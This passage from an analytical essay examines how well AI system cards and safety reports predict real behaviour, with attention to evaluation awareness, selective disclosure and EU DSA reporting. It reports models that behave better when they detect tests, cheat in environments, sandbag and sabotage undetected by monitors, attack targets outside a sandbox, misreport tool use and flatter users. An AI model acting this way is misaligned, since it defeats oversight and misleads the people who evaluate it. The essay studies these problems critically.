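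The underlying scores suggest why challenging prompts did badly. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on them rose in eight of the nine categories that both methods covered, with a tie in the ninth. The real rate rose in only five. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the failure rate on challenging prompts fell in the same eight categories, while the real rate fell in six. The scores may mostly reflect how cautious each model was in general when it faced a hard prompt, and contain little information about particular kinds of misbehaviour. (GPT-5.1's poor scores also show that a test built from old failures doesn't guarantee a win for the newer model.)

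The results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 resemble the example of the imaginary company with its 200 old failures. Between the two models, the failure rate on challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, such as fraud, fell from 7.7% to 0.0%. OpenAI called this a statistically significant improvement in the GPT-5.4 card. But in real use, the rate of such misbehaviour went from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies, a difference small enough to be chance at these sample sizes.

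The size and ranking of failure rates on challenging prompts also differ from those in real use. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of challenging harassment prompts and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real use, disallowed sexual content was more common, at 110.2 per 100,000 replies compared with 63.4 for harassment. OpenAI wrote in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) that it was using challenging prompts for system cards and launch decisions. Most published safety scores therefore come from the kind of test that predicted real changes less well.

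### Where the simulation failed

Simulation did much less well against the very crude assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the results they later observed. Simulation beat the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, although they had predicted it would be better.

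They point out that simulation did better than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and did worse mainly where little had changed. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody knows before a release which categories will change, and the no-change assumption was bound to do badly in categories selected for having changed a lot. Still, simulation can sometimes give advance warning of a change, as the first row of this table shows, which the no-change assumption can never do. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

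| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst error, in the last row, is for "calculator hacking", when a model does arithmetic with its web browser and then behaves as if it had searched for something. Simulation predicted that this would almost disappear with GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, making the forecast 21 times too low.

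To find the source of the errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This guaranteed that the users' messages were right, so any remaining error had to come from the artificial environment in which the model wrote its replies. Most of the largest errors came from that environment. The team had run the model with different software from ChatGPT's, and has since fixed the mismatch. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, which is a big improvement but could still hide a doubling.

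The emotional-reliance figures matter more to ordinary users. Simulation predicted a small fall, but the real rate rose 2.5-fold. Tests with simulated users also wrongly suggested an improvement. At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 did better than earlier models on all of them, including the one for emotional reliance. Some of the rise may have come from a change in how people used ChatGPT. If more people turned to it for companionship that March, the real rate would have gone up even without a change in the model. OpenAI's published figures can't show how much of the rise came from users and how much from the model.

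The GPT-5.4 card included some early forecasts. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with its harassment policy, so about 47 per 100,000 would not. It expected the real violation rate to be lower because the estimate ignored the safeguards around the model. Williams and colleagues later measured 63 per 100,000, slightly above GPT-5.2's 56. OpenAI had described these forecasts mainly as a check for very large increases, and they are accurate enough for that. According to OpenAI, the median forecast across the study was off by a factor of 1.5. The method generally cannot detect changes smaller than that.

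To its credit, the team reported two mistakes it found in its analysis after seeing the outcomes, even though correcting each one weakened its case for simulation. After the corrections, simulation still gave better estimates than challenging prompts in six of nine categories. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference that large slightly less than one time in 20. But the team warns against treating this result as confirmation, because it made the corrections after seeing the data.

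### Rates that move between releases

Williams and colleagues also tracked the real rates week by week. In the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did between models. Variation between models tended to be the larger of the two only in the categories that varied most.

The study can't separate the possible reasons for this variation. OpenAI rewrote the system instructions and made other adjustments while the models were in use, so part of the variation may be drift, meaning that the product changed while its name stayed the same. The mix of users and topics also shifts from week to week. Chance probably contributes too. The sample for GPT-5 contains about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week if spread evenly. A behaviour that occurs 35 times per 100,000 replies would then appear about five times a week on average, and could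 easily appear three times one week and seven the next.

Whatever causes this variation, it makes two launch documents harder to compare. A company that measured the old model in one week and the new model in another could mistake ordinary variation for the effect of the release. If much of the variation is drift, reports tied to launches also leave out a large part of how the system's behaviour changes.

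### Models that recognise a test

Even a realistic test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. The ability to recognise tests is called evaluation awareness, and it matters here because it is increasing. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10% of cases, both in tests and in real use. The new model also misbehaves in 10% of cases in real use, but it recognises half of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. The reported rate falls from 10% to 5% even though behaviour in real use has not improved.

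Models can easily recognise most conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question. GPT-5.2 was much less likely to bring up testing unprompted. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases from conventional alignment tests, depending on the group, it wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real traffic.

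The figures for newer models are higher. The safety lab Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release, and OpenAI published the results in the model's card. Astra's written reasoning included references to being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

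Anthropic looks for signs that a model recognises a test both inside the model and in what it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reviews the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, a grader judged that the model's internal recognition of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32%, 35% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct for the distortion in the results.

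*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that indicates how large the distortion could be. Two Claude models had a chance to cheat in a test environment, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
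| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the line, the newer model cheats about 40% less often than the older one, compared with 87% less often when the line is included. A company that tested only the version with the line would therefore report a much larger improvement than one that tested only the version without it. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment with an unusually blatant cue, so the exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight.

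Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, and that it is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. These findings may be unrelated. But if the model flatters people less when it suspects a test, that suspicion would account for part of the measured drop in sycophancy.

Replaying real conversations makes tests more realistic, but models may still recognise them as tests. Before launching Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks and counted 34 flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown such awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer serious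 flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. The test awareness visible in Astra's reasoning therefore doesn't explain its better result. Astra may also have recognised tests without writing so, which could explain the result, and OpenAI had found it much more able than earlier models to control what it writes in its reasoning.

### Self-harm and GPT-5.6 Sol

Challenging tests and real use sometimes give conflicting results, and it isn't clear which to believe. On self-harm, for example, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in long simulated conversations, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses among real users.

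The selection effect can't explain this, because it normally favours the new model. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and the new model still did worse. A decline on such a test is therefore usually more informative than an improvement, but it doesn't prove that the model behaves worse in real use. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing, while the rate in real use nearly halved.

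The experiment on real users may have been too small to detect an increase in unsafe replies about self-harm. GPT-5.4 gave roughly four such replies per 100,000. At that rate, OpenAI would need around 600,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. It has enough users for that, but the card gives neither the size of the experiment nor a margin of error, so readers can't tell whether "no increase" means that the rate held steady or that the experiment was too small to detect a change.

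Both findings could also be correct. Suppose 1% of conversations about self-harm are as long and difficult as the simulated ones. The old model mishandles 10% of those and the new model mishandles 20%, while both mishandle 1% of the rest. The overall failure rate then rises from 1.09% to 1.19%, which even a large experiment would probably miss. But the people in the difficult conversations would face twice the risk, and they may be in the most danger.

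Safeguards or unrealistic simulated users could also explain the gap. OpenAI could narrow this down by rerunning the simulated conversations with the safeguards on and publishing how many real conversations about self-harm its experiment included. Until then, readers can conclude only that the new model is probably no worse for most people and may be worse in long, difficult conversations.

### Why companies still need challenging prompts

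Companies still have reason to use challenging prompts alongside representative ones. OpenAI regards simulation as an addition to targeted tests, which it calls better for rare but severe risks. In its experiments, simulation couldn't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would happen about 100 times a month in a product that handled a billion conversations a month.

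The replayed coding tasks illustrate the difference. In more than 54,000 of them, OpenAI found no misbehaviour by Astra at the highest level of severity, where the model's action is part of a broader harmful plan. The UK AI Security Institute took the opposite approach and built a situation that ordinary work would rarely produce. It simulated very hard hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. According to the Astra card, the model went after targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in two of 500 runs. (Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that affected its behaviour. Awareness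 of a test could make a model more reckless as well as more careful.)

Resistance to jailbreaks should be measured against the best attacks available rather than a sample of ordinary use, because an attacker looks for a prompt that works and then reuses it. Samples of past use also fall short for testing new abilities. If a company gives its chatbot control of people's email for the first time, old conversations won't contain the requests that people will now make.

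Another limit of simulation is that it replaces only one reply, so the new model always continues a conversation that the old model has shaped. If the new model would have gradually steered someone towards a delusion, or away from one, over a long conversation, the earlier messages won't reflect it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but a test with an adaptive simulated user is better suited to detecting this kind of failure.

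The two approaches can also be combined. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from the kinds of conversation where failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. In the earlier example, 1% of conversations involve a person in distress, and the chatbot mishandles 10% of those and 0.1% of the others. A company could test 5,000 conversations of each kind. The raw failure rate would be 5.05%, but weighting each group by its share of real use gives 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%, which is the true rate. The company would get a precise figure for the people most at risk and an unbiased one for everybody. To do this, it has to know how common each kind of conversation is and pick cases at random within each kind. A collection of old failures can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows what share of real use it represents.

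## Whether unfavourable results get published

The fifth premise is that the company would have published the result whatever it showed. If publication depends on the result, the company is practising selective disclosure. Outsiders can rarely detect this, because an unpublished result normally leaves no trace. A leak once revealed it in the case of Facebook's widely viewed content report.

### Facebook's shelved report

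Facebook published the first edition of its report on popular posts on August 18, 2021, covering April to June. Most of the top posts were memes, recipes and heartwarming stories about animals. According to Qatar Tribune's *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*, a reprint of a *New York Times* story, vice president Guy Rosen spoke of "a long journey" to become "by far the most transparent platform on the internet".

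Two days later, the *Times* revealed that Facebook had prepared a similar report on January to March but had not published it. According to WHYY's *Facebook’s most viewed article in early 2021 raised doubt about COVID vaccine*, the most viewed link in that report was a news story about a Florida doctor who had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Nearly 54 million people in the United States saw it. The 19th most popular Page belonged to *The Epoch Times*, which the *Times* described as spreading right-wing conspiracy theories.

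Hendrix (2021), in *Document*, quotes the newspaper's account, which drew on internal emails. The report was nearly ready for release when executives, including chief marketing officer Alex Schultz, debated whether it would cause a public relations problem. The company then shelved it.

Facebook released the report the day after the *Times* story. Spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had held it back because it wanted to make "key fixes to the system". He also wrote that Facebook was "guilty of cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company" and that criticism of this was "not unfair". He told the *Washington Post* that one of the fixes concerned a technical bug. Gizmodo compared the two editions in *Facebook Releases Shelved Transparency Report on Its Most Popular Posts*, found their formats nearly identical and couldn't tell what Facebook had fixed.

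Facebook may have had both motives. But if the fixes had been the only obstacle, it could have applied them to the first-quarter data and published both editions in August. It released the earlier one only after the *Times* had a copy.

The story about the doctor was factual. The original version reported that nobody had found a link between the vaccine and the death, and a later update added that the medical examiner didn't have enough evidence to decide. Stone fairly used it to show how hard misinformation is to define. The shelved report therefore didn't show that Facebook had broken its own rules, or even that its most popular link was false. It would simply have looked bad while the White House was accusing the company of doing too little about health misinformation.

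The published edition also included an unfavourable result, as a subscription page for *The Epoch Times* was among the ten most viewed links and was seen by about 44.2 million accounts. Still, anyone who read only that edition would have formed too favourable a view of a typical quarter. They would have had no reason to suspect this, because nobody outside the company knew an earlier report existed.

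### When silence should count as bad news

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied when a firm's silence should make people suspicious. They concluded that if a firm can stay silent but can't lie, and buyers know that it has the information, almost every firm will disclose.

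Suppose the quality of each firm's product is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Each firm knows its own level and wants buyers to think as highly of it as possible. If every firm stayed silent, buyers would guess the average, 3, so firms at levels 4 and 5 would do better by disclosing. Once they do, buyers know that a silent firm is at level 3 or below and lower their guess to 2. Firms at level 3 then do better by disclosing too, and so on.

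| Levels still silent | Buyers' guess about a silent firm | Levels that now gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Eventually only the worst firms stay silent, and buyers correctly infer that they are the worst. If this held for AI companies, the fifth premise would hardly matter, because readers could treat every missing result as a bad one.

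Later work found several reasons why this process stops early. Ronald Dye pointed out in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that buyers may not know whether a firm has a result at all. Suppose half of the firms never tested their product, so they have nothing to publish, and their average quality is 3. If tested firms at levels 1 and 2 also stay silent, the average quality of all silent firms is about 2.6. A firm at level 2 then gains by staying silent, because buyers can't distinguish it from the untested firms.

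Disclosure can also be costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose it costs a firm as much as the firm would gain if buyers guessed its quality to be 0.8 of a level higher. Firms at level 3 still disclose, because this raises the buyers' guess from 2 to 3. Buyers then guess 1.5 for firms that stay silent. Firms at level 2 would raise that guess by only 0.5 if they disclosed, so they stay silent.

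People may also not be suspicious enough of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed it. The guesser earned more for accuracy, and the first player earned more when the guess was high. The first players mostly revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones, and guessers who had been told nothing guessed too high on average. When players learned the true number after every round, the guessers became more sceptical.

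A firm can gain by staying silent if some buyers read nothing into its silence. If half of all buyers guess that a silent firm is at level 3, while the other half correctly guess 1.5, the average guess is 2.25, so a firm at level 2 is better off silent.

All three obstacles exist for AI companies. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has run a test. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, so it had no score to publish. Outsiders would have seen no difference if it had run such a test and withheld a bad score.

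This uncertainty is much smaller when the company has published the measure before. If three system cards in a row include a score and the next one doesn't, the company clearly knew how to run the test. Readers should therefore be more suspicious when a result disappears from a series than when a company has never published it. (OpenAI's removal of two monitorability tests in 2026 is a milder case, because it published the poor scores and its reasons first.)

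Publishing a score costs little once somebody has run the test, but the consequences can be expensive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that reporting risks could make a company more likely to be sued by people harmed by those risks. In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs the same whatever the result. A legal cost that comes mostly from publishing bad results is worse for readers, because it gives companies an extra reason to hide those results.

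Like the players who got no feedback, readers of system cards have little chance to learn how sceptical to be, because they almost never find out what a company left out. The theory also assumes that the firm has a single result whose absence is obvious. A system card can contain dozens of results chosen from a much larger number, and few readers will notice that one is missing.

### Missing and late documents

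A company can leave out all its results by not publishing a model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its model card on April 16. Google had described the March release as experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14 without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model.

Two months later, OpenAI also released o3-pro without its own system card. It used the same underlying model as o3 but did more computing for each answer, so OpenAI referred readers to o3's card. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replied that the point of a system card is that the model isn't the only thing that matters. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so.

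None of these cases shows that a company hid a bad result. Google eventually published, and OpenAI gave reasons unrelated to test scores. The reasons are still unsatisfying, because people could use all three models whatever the companies called them. A missing card also leaves a gap in the record for anyone tracking behaviour over time, whether or not the company withheld it on purpose.

OpenAI was more punctual in 2026, publishing cards for the August updates to GPT-5.6 and for GPT-6 Astra on the days it released them. But the Astra card initially lacked important qualifications. Six days after launch, OpenAI expanded the section on alignment to warn that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model, and how its honeypot test, on which Astra scored a perfect 0%, related to that training.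 People who read the card only on launch day missed these points, which affect how much weight the good results deserve.

Cards also leave out models that a company decides not to launch. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved a planned Astra launch around the start of October after the model failed the company's safety tests. That is how such tests should work, and this failure became public. But cards normally accompany launches, so they mostly describe models that passed and are a poor guide to how often training produces a model that fails.

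### The best of many results

A company can also run the same test many times and publish the best score. The clearest evidence of this comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses millions of these votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of the models it was compared with.

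Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions privately and put only their preferred one on the public leaderboard. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories.

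Choosing the highest score overstates a version's true strength, even if every version is equally good. Each measured score is the version's true strength plus some luck, and the highest score probably includes good luck. If the versions are equally good and the luck follows a normal distribution, the best of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true value, the best of 10 about 1.5, and the best of 27 about two.

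Singh and colleagues tested how much this matters on the real site by submitting two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, so a company that submitted 27 identical copies could expect its best score to be about 22 points too high.

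They also tried two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Some of this gap may be real. Picking a version that people prefer improves the product, and the company can fairly advertise it, so only the part of the gap that comes from luck is misleading.

The study doesn't establish how large the distortion was for any particular company, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of the private versions. The results they give for their simulations are also inconsistent. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. They acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and supplied the models for these experiments. The Arena's organisers disputed much of the criticism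 and argued that any developer could submit several models. But the basic statistical point, that publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result, doesn't depend on the simulations or on who was allowed to take part.

Safety test results can also look too good when a company releases the version that scored best. Developers typically finish training with several candidate versions and choose one. Suppose a company has 27 candidates that each misbehave in 2% of conversations, and it tests each on 1,000 conversations. It should expect about 20 failures per candidate, but the best will have about 12 on average. If the company releases that one and publishes its score, the report will show a failure rate of about 1.2%. If the previous report correctly gave 2%, readers will see a 40% drop even though the true rate hasn't changed.

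A company can avoid this by choosing a version with one set of conversations and then testing it on a fresh set for the card. It could also state how many candidates it tried, so that readers can allow for luck in a score that was the best of 27.

### Topics left out

Wan and colleagues provide the broadest record of what developers leave out. Their index gives each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. Twelve of the 13 companies they scored in 2025 published tests of what their models can do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which readers need to know to judge whether a model had been trained on the answers.

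Companies were also reluctant to publish what happens after a launch. On average, they disclosed 25% of the information the index covers on use and 29% of the information it covers on impact. None gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Like a series of system cards, these scores are hard to compare across years, so they don't necessarily show that companies became much more open and then much more secretive. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and made several others harder to meet. It also included four companies for the first time, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, came last with 14 points each.

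The decline is only partly due to the newcomers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored lower than in the previous year, by an average of 15.5 points. The change in how the team collected information also matters. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, and in these reports companies disclosed previously non-public information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, submitted no report, so the team searched for their information itself.

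Stronger evidence comes from facts that a company has stopped publishing. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it didn't. Changes to the scoring can't explain this omission. AI21 Labs was still one of the three most open companies in 2025, so even a company with a good score can stop reporting on a topic.

A company can leave out a topic without disclosing selectively. If it never publishes usage statistics, it isn't choosing the flattering ones, and its readers lack information but aren't misled. The fifth premise fails when the company starts or stops covering a topic because of how favourable the numbers are.

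IBM scored 95 out of 100, so a company can disclose nearly everything. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which have their own reasons to ask about risks, and faces different pressures from a company with a popular chatbot. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked fourth to eighth. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. This is quite different from the contest to disclose that Grossman and Milgrom described.

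### Bad news beneath a good headline

A company can publish an unfavourable result and still arrange the document so that few people notice it. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists three areas in which Mythos 5 did worse than earlier models:

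- The UK AI Security Institute found it about seven times more likely to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test and evaluate its own behaviour.
- The model and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection.
- It handled the risk of self-harm less well.

Anthropic's card included all of this, but Simula complains that the company reported it "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The researchers call this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and consider the problem industry-wide. They also credit Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about how its model compares with others and about test material that had leaked into the training data, although it had stopped disclosing some details about the leaked material.

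Emphasis is a much less serious problem than suppression for anyone who reads the whole card. Anthropic even included an outside organisation's unfavourable finding. But most people learn about a card from its summary or from news stories based on the summary. If the summary describes a safer model and the declines appear only in the main text, most readers will believe that behaviour improved on every measure.

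Deciding what belongs in the headline also takes some judgement. A sevenfold increase could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, and only the second would clearly deserve first place in a summary. A fairer rule would have a company list every measure that got significantly worse in one place near the start, with the old and new figures, so that it had less room to choose which ones to feature.

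### Bad news that companies do publish

Companies publish a fair amount that makes them look bad, so the case against the fifth premise is easy to overstate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists, among the seven most important things to know about the launch, that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

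OpenAI put this in a bold statement on a short page, which avoids the problem Simula described. The company softened the statement by noting that most of the evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitors. That qualification is relevant, and OpenAI added that it was taking the trend seriously.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had declined on self-harm, and it published the forecasts that its researchers got badly wrong. In October 2026 Google disclosed that a training mistake had taught a model to hide its shortcuts.

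Some of these disclosures are better evidence than others that companies voluntarily publish some bad results. OpenAI published its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o after users had posted many examples on social media, so it had little to gain from staying silent. Google's training mistake and Astra's reduced monitorability are better evidence because they would have been much harder for an outsider to discover.

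Some results that seem unfavourable also advertise the model. OpenAI's first point about Astra was that it had reached the "Critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. From this warning about misuse, customers also learn that the model is extremely capable. Worse handling of self-harm has no such benefit, so publishing that result is stronger evidence that a company is willing to report unfavourable findings.

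A company can publish some unfavourable results and still leave out others. Suppose it runs 40 tests on an old and a new model that behave identically. By chance, the new model does slightly better on 20 and slightly worse on the other 20. If the company publishes all 20 improvements and 10 of the declines, readers may well see the declines and conclude that the company is being frank. But two-thirds of the published results will be improvements, even though the new model behaves no better than the old one.

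An individual unfavourable result is still usually more credible than a favourable one. The company had a reason to leave it out, so it is unlikely to have picked that result over better ones. The result may be wrong for other reasons, such as a faulty grader.

### Reasons for withholding

Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. Details of a test for biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon, and a list of jailbreaks that still work would mainly help attackers. Publishing tests based on real conversations could expose the people who took part in those conversations. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which will then score well because they have seen the answers.

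Wan and colleagues are not entirely persuaded by the security concerns that Anthropic and Google have both given as a reason for withholding some information. Both companies disclose what they do to stop people stealing their models, a subject on which secrecy might seem especially important. The researchers think that providing the level of detail the index asks for on this subject reduces security little, if at all.

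These reasons mostly apply to the test material and methods, and seldom to the overall score. A company can withhold every question in a biology test and still report that the failure rate rose from 4% to 6%. Sometimes the score is sensitive too, because attackers can use the result of a test for a dangerous ability to judge whether a model is worth trying. But they learn something from a low score as well as a high one, so a company that withholds scores for security reasons should also withhold favourable ones.

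Readers could distinguish caution from selective disclosure if companies decided before running a test whether to publish the score, because the decision then couldn't depend on the result. OpenAI's researchers came close to this when they registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance. System cards generally don't state which results the company had committed to publishing, so readers can't tell whether it withheld a result for security reasons or to avoid embarrassment.

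### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, publicly criticised the company in October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years and had been responsible for the safety reports that accompanied 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic* published on October 3.

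Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that Robinson, the employee who resigned, objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a product, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. In one of his examples, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

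He called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he complained, in words Constantin quotes, that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a rather sensational Chinese account of the essay, he also questioned whether existing safety tests can reveal a model's real intentions.

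In the passages quoted in these news reports, Robinson writes about pace and care and doesn't accuse OpenAI of withholding test results. He was well placed to know about any unfavourable results missing from the 12 reports, so this is evidence that suppression was not his main worry. The evidence is only mild, because departing employees may have duties of confidentiality and other teams might not have shared all their results with him.

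His criticism still matters for the fifth premise, because a company that hurries between launches has less time to look for problems and can't publish results of tests it never ran. In Dye's terms, haste increases the number of companies that are silent because they have nothing to disclose, so a company with a bad result can hide among them more easily.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. The work with outside testers could help readers of its reports the most, provided the testers are free to publish what they find.

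## Whether a legal duty makes reports more informative

Facebook could shelve its report on early 2021 because no law required the company to publish it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must publish their yearly risk assessments and audits, even when the results are embarrassing. The first of these services have been doing assessments since August 2023, long enough to see whether compulsory reports are better evidence of how a system has changed than voluntary ones.

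### From assessment to publication

Four articles of the act set out the process:

1. Under Article 34, the company assesses the risks arising from how its service is designed, how it works and how people use it, including its recommender systems. It does this at least once a year, and also before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
2. Under Article 35, it takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has identified.
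3. Under Article 37, an independent auditor, paid by the company, examines whether it has complied with the act. If the auditor finds fault, the company must respond in a further report.
4. Under Article 42, the company sends all these documents to the European Commission and its national regulator and publishes a version for everyone else. It may remove confidential information, details that would weaken its security, and anything that could harm users or public security. The regulators still get the full text, along with the reasons for each removal.

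The public version arrives late, because the company can wait for the audit report and then take up to three months. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) dates the first 19 designations to April 25, 2023. Those services had four months to comply, so their first assessments were due around the end of August. The first set came out in November 2024, about 15 months later, and some of its reports were already the companies' second.

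According to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, TikTok's 2026 report includes figures for April 2025 to March 2026. When they published their analysis on December 1, 2026, those figures were between eight and 20 months old. If TikTok keeps to this schedule, the public will not see figures on a change it made in April 2026 until late 2027.

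### What the duty secures

The act most strengthens the premise that companies publish unfavourable results. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub is very unlikely to have published this rating voluntarily. The reports are also good evidence that it did not change its policy on age checks between the two years.

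That conclusion is easy to reach because a reader only needs to know whether a feature exists. The act helps much less with identifying changes in how often something happens. It lists the kinds of risk that companies must assess, but it sets no metrics, no baseline and no threshold at which a risk becomes unacceptable. A company that reports every year can therefore measure something different each time.

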